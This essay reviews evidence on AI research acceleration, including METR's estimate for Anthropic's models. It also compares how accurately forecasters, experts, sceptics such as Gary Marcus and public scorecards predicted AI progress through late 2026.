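Eleven weeks later, the evidence about research speed looked very different. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results.

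The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI is responsible for about 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guesses, it adds 0.72, which gives the factor of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

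Even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. It was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August the group had thought AI progress was behind the scenario.

For a new forecast, they used the same model but kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up from AI was about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because this meant slower growth than in a typical simulation from the first set. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Based on these results and other evidence, the whole group called 2027 likely.

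If a rival model had given such a speed-up a 40% chance, its odds of being right relative to theirs would now be at least ten times higher than before. Their model failed because AI progressed faster than it allowed for, the opposite of what critics of early AGI dates would predict. Doubters also forecast badly. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

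The size of the failure depends on METR's estimate, though, which is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR would not be surprised by 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, and Greenblatt would have been right.

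Outsiders can't settle this, because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Cotra points out that the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

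Public statements could also mislead. In August Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure well below two. Anthropic did add in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

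*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different explanation for the speed-up. Anthropic may have benefited from training models to reason at length before answering, a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited AI assistants with that, because they weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

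METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it doesn't think they explain most of the current pace. If a training method caused the change, Anthropic's models should keep improving at roughly the new rate in 2027. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising, which Cotra considers a reasonable default expectation. Another assessment like METR's in autumn 2027 would help distinguish the two explanations, unless Anthropic has slowed down by then, as Amodei has urged the industry to do.

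### How far the signs can reach

For years the METR time horizon was the most convenient sign to watch, but the best models are becoming too capable for it to measure well. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly twelve hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

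She didn't take the twelve hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and it has only guessed how long a person would need for many of them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent both with AI having hardly improved since January and with it having already passed the level she had given it only a 20% chance of reaching by December.

Even if the horizon were measured precisely, it would be unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder. Greenblatt notes that METR compares AI with good software engineers, while full automation requires beating the best ones at the hardest problems. He thinks AI often takes more than a year to get from the first level to the second.

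Measures of code have a similar weakness. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on things AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding which experiment to run. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how such bottlenecks affect Anthropic's researchers, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI may come to make those decisions well, and then the bottleneck would disappear.

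Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by measuring the models instead of the people building them. But it mainly covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and a country of geniuses would also have to handle problems that nobody has specified.

Powerful AI would also require more than automating engineering. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that it could come one to four years later, although he saw some force in the argument that AI would close that gap quickly by improving itself. He wrote that even if AI took over all engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not. Missed checkpoints would not completely rule out powerful AI by that date either, because an unexpected breakthrough could let AI catch up. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened about once a decade.

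## Whose predictions about AI have held up best?

Since 2022, people who expected AI's abilities to grow quickly have been more accurate than people who expected slow growth. Sceptics have a better record on how much AI would change the economy, although many optimists agreed with them about that.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what AI had achieved by October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks only slightly.

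Todd joined LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters, in August 2025, so his own forecasts are among those he scores. He isn't lenient with himself, reporting that three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given and the other two were much too low. But in March 2025 he had published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI supports that argument.

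The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a second source for the experts' forecast on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. It reports that experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study gave even odds of a 55% score by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 55% by 2027. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
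| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for any group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

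Some forecasts were better than the averages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. Even they probably underestimated the pace of progress, since AI had come most of the way to 60% by the end of 2025.

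Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small rises in low scores. On a steady trend, low scores tend to grow by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

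His comparison covers only eighteen months, during which AI progressed unusually fast. Someone who always expects AI to speed up would do well in such a period and badly in a slow one, so the period is too short to distinguish good judgement from a lucky bias.

Todd is also rather generous to company leaders. He says that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But he worked out this rule after the events, and it lets a prediction take up to three times as long as stated. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human within about 20 months. Tripling that would give him until spring 2029.

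People who expected AGI soon did not always underestimate the next year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast of 62% on a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low, and their forecast of 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs was 7 points too high. Their worst error was expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure would have raised a typical forecast only to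 about $19 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier and more formal comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of these now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

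| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, superforecasters much more than experts. But over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, experts by more. Superforecasters seem to doubt new technology in general, which made them more accurate than experts on hydrogen but less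 accurate on AI. Their record on AI shows that they had no special insight into this field, not that they are poor forecasters.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Cleo Nardo likewise attributes the best forecasting records on AI to people who took trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. An example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo says its technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, mostly held up, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not.

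Superforecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that their most common view of AI had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by the panel's eighth survey.

### Famous mathematical problems

The largest known errors concern mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

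OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The researchers had expected to wait thirty years. Todd's forecast was little better, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

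A number that low was easy to justify at the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems. One solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance of another in the 28 months between August 2025 and the end of 2027. But this figure is based entirely on human mathematicians and doesn't account for how quickly AI was improving.

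Some forecasts can remain unresolved despite these results because of their wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Seventeen people had answered, with a median of December 2035. Both people and AI contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution, and journals are slow, so the question could stay open for some time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, and the Navier–Stokes solution clearly meets that condition. The survey collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

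In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers, without help, as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. Litt would win $250 if he was right and lose $750 if he was wrong, which is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

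Litt conceded in August 2026 because he expected AI to write such a paper soon, though it had not yet done so. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had noticed which abilities AI lacked and assumed it would need them. Some turned out to be easy to add, and AI could do without others because it was superhuman in other areas.

He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he says is "definitely not true". Results on other open problems support him. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI solves almost 90% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which have known answers. Of 49 open problems the same project had collected, AI alone had solved five by autumn 2026, and people working with AI had solved another five.

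### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has done more than most sceptics to make his doubts testable. At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, describe how the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the stake to half a million. AI would count as AGI if it could do at least three of five things:

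- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk never replied. Marcus says that he has since offered Musk a million dollars on each of two later predictions, again without an answer.

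Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, the two agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They kept four from the earlier list, dropping only the cooking, and added three that skilled people can do: writing accurate short biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning a new video game within hours. The last three are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, counted as separate tasks, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help.

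If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. A panel acceptable to both men will decide. At these odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of success (20,000 ÷ 22,000), and Marcus's for anyone who sees more than a 9% chance of failure, though the agreement includes a request that readers not infer his beliefs from the odds. If Marcus wins, the result will be strong evidence that Brundage was overconfident, but much weaker evidence of how good Marcus's judgement is.

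AI can fail at most two of the tasks, so it must complete at least one of the three that would win a person a major prize. One reader commented that those three go beyond AGI and verge on superintelligence. By many definitions, then, AGI could exist at the end of 2027 and Marcus would still win.

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected Marcus to win his bet with Brundage but to be wrong about the one he had offered Musk in 2022. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. A related question gave a 96% chance that at least three of the achievements he had proposed would happen before 2030, which was the number his offer to Musk required.

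In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That seems to understate AI's progress on at least one of them. An OpenAI model has checked the company's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. This is strong evidence that AI can put difficult mathematics into that form, but to pass the bet's test, an AI has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus has an interest in a low count, as Brundage has in a high one. Their judges have not ruled, and the deadline is almost thirteen months away.

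### Forecasts that AI would disappoint

Marcus has had clear successes and at least one clear failure. He correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. But in July 2025, according to Todd, he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who got this right.

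Sceptics have also lost money betting against the AI industry. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) bet on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was. Early in 2026 his opponent asked to be paid, since Anthropic's revenue had already easily passed its target. The loss is weak evidence about Remmelt's judgement, because at those odds he only needed to believe that a crash had more than a one in six chance.

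The sceptics' most accurate prediction has been that AI would have little effect on the wider economy so far. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and Marcus cites weak American productivity figures. People who forecast large effects by now were badly wrong. In 2025, for example, one commentator predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would start replacing half of all white-collar jobs within six months. A superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because regulation and other practical obstacles delay its use.

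This success doesn't distinguish sceptics from optimists very well, though. Todd himself wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he says most forecasters agreed. Because nearly everyone made this prediction, its success is not evidence that AGI is far off.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, made a riskier prediction that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people. They argued that human experts are already close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast such events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a great test case and expects a decisive answer by about the middle of 2028.

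Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction still holds, but barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions. If AI stops improving at about this level, the prediction will have been right, though many people doubted it.

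### Raising the standard after each success

Forecasters who expect AGI soon can avoid being proved wrong by moving the date later, and sceptics can do so by making the test harder whenever AI passes it.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that twenty years ago, even cautious colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem would be the time to panic. Now that it has happened, he writes, some people reply that of course AI can do that, and name another feat that would change their minds, then another when AI manages that one. Aaronson calls this a "neverending shell game" and says that he has simply kept to the sceptical position of 2006 and updated it with the news.

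Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is near. They say that AI solving a famous problem would convince them, because it has a 50% chance of happening if AGI is near and 5% if it isn't. When AI solves one, the odds should rise tenfold, from 1:19 to 10:19, or a probability of 34%. If the sceptic stays at 5% and says the problem was never a good test, they are admitting that their earlier statement was wrong, and they should be less sure of the next test they propose.

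Sometimes a test does turn out to be worse than it looked. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion. Litt learned that AI could do outstanding mathematics while lacking many of a mathematician's skills. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) makes a similar point about the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. He writes that they might be a real step towards AGI or might come from a clever method that works only where a computer can check the answers. He complains that OpenAI disclosed too little about its method or failures for anyone to tell which.

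That objection is fair if it comes with a new test. A sceptic who doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to other work could name a field where computers can't check the answers, such as legal reasoning, and say what result by what date would prove them wrong.

Marcus's two lists show how hard it can be to judge whether someone has raised the standard. In 2022, three tasks out of five were enough for AGI, and none required exceptional talent. In 2024, AI had to do eight out of ten, including at least one at the level of a major prize. But he wrote both lists in advance, the second has an earlier deadline, and Brundage accepted it. If AI completes three of the original five by 2029, Marcus should admit that it has met his 2022 definition of AGI, even if he has won the later bet.

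Some sceptics have openly changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revisits an article from a year earlier, in which he wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks this was probably true at the time. But he had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool because they produced few insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and he abandoned that view once they began to solve open problems in mathematics.

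### What public scorecards count

Several people and organisations keep scorecards of AI predictions, and their results differ enormously. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions in September 2026. Five were settled, and only one had come true: Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

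- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years
- Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code
- Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The 20% success rate may not reflect AI predictions in general, because the site, by its own description, picks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and moderate predictions rarely make headlines. The rate is also based on only five predictions. Even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

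Deadlines distort the list further. By 2026, a prediction for 2025 has to be right or wrong, while one for the 2030s usually stays open. For example, the ledger lists as pending the claim that human-level AI is a decade away, made by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic. The median forecast of 2054 for solving a famous mathematical problem was about 28 years too late, but it is not among the five settled predictions, and few people would have called it loud.

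A forecaster's record also depends on the test used to grade it. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should stop training them. The ledger's test was whether the number of radiologists fell, and that number rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But a machine can outperform radiologists without replacing them, though he would probably have missed a five-year deadline on performance as well.

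Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, reviews predictions every year. She graded eleven about 2025 and marked one as correct (Marcus's about the ten tasks) and one as partially correct. Nearly all the others overestimated what AI would do. She points out a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

One prediction she marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. It missed by about nine months, which was far closer than the median AI researcher's guess. A scorecard that records only whether the deadline was met doesn't show how close a prediction came.

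The State of AI Report, whose team grades its own predictions, has a much better record. Its accuracy rate depends on how much credit you give its 13 partly correct predictions.

| Scorecard | Predictions graded | Success rate if partial hits count as misses | If they count as half | If they count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| jessicata, for 2025 | 11 | 9% | 14% | 18% |
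| State of AI Report | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

None of these percentages measures skill by itself, because nobody has adjusted them for difficulty. A forecaster could get 100% by predicting that next year's models will be better than this year's. *Hurtling through 2026* partly solves this by stating probabilities. Its list of tasks for AI in 2026 includes easier ones rated 80% likely and harder ones rated 20%. The easier tasks include solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and the harder ones include writing a text adventure, from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as a named classic. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should complete about four in five of the easier tasks and one in five of the harder ones, and completing all of them would suggest that the forecasts were too cautious.

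### From short-range accuracy to a date for AGI

Even a perfect record of forecasting test results and revenue would be only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive, because no forecast of AGI has yet come true. Sarma and colleagues stress this limit. They also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

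The two largest sets of results don't help much in deciding which of those people to believe. In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including risks from AI.

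One reason is that people who expect the same test scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates differ largely because Erdil thinks test scores are weaker evidence of progress towards AGI than Lifland does, so another year of rising scores can't settle their disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar disagreement over whether AI's gains in mathematics and programming will extend to other fields.

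The researchers who guessed that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054 were about 28 years too late. They may be just as wrong about AGI, so it would be reasonable to give less weight to their later dates for it, but nobody knows how much to correct them. Their error was on a task whose answers a computer can check. Computers can't check much of the work people do for a living, and forecasts of slow change in that work have so far held up.

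Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones and independent testing of the models behind influential forecasts. The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
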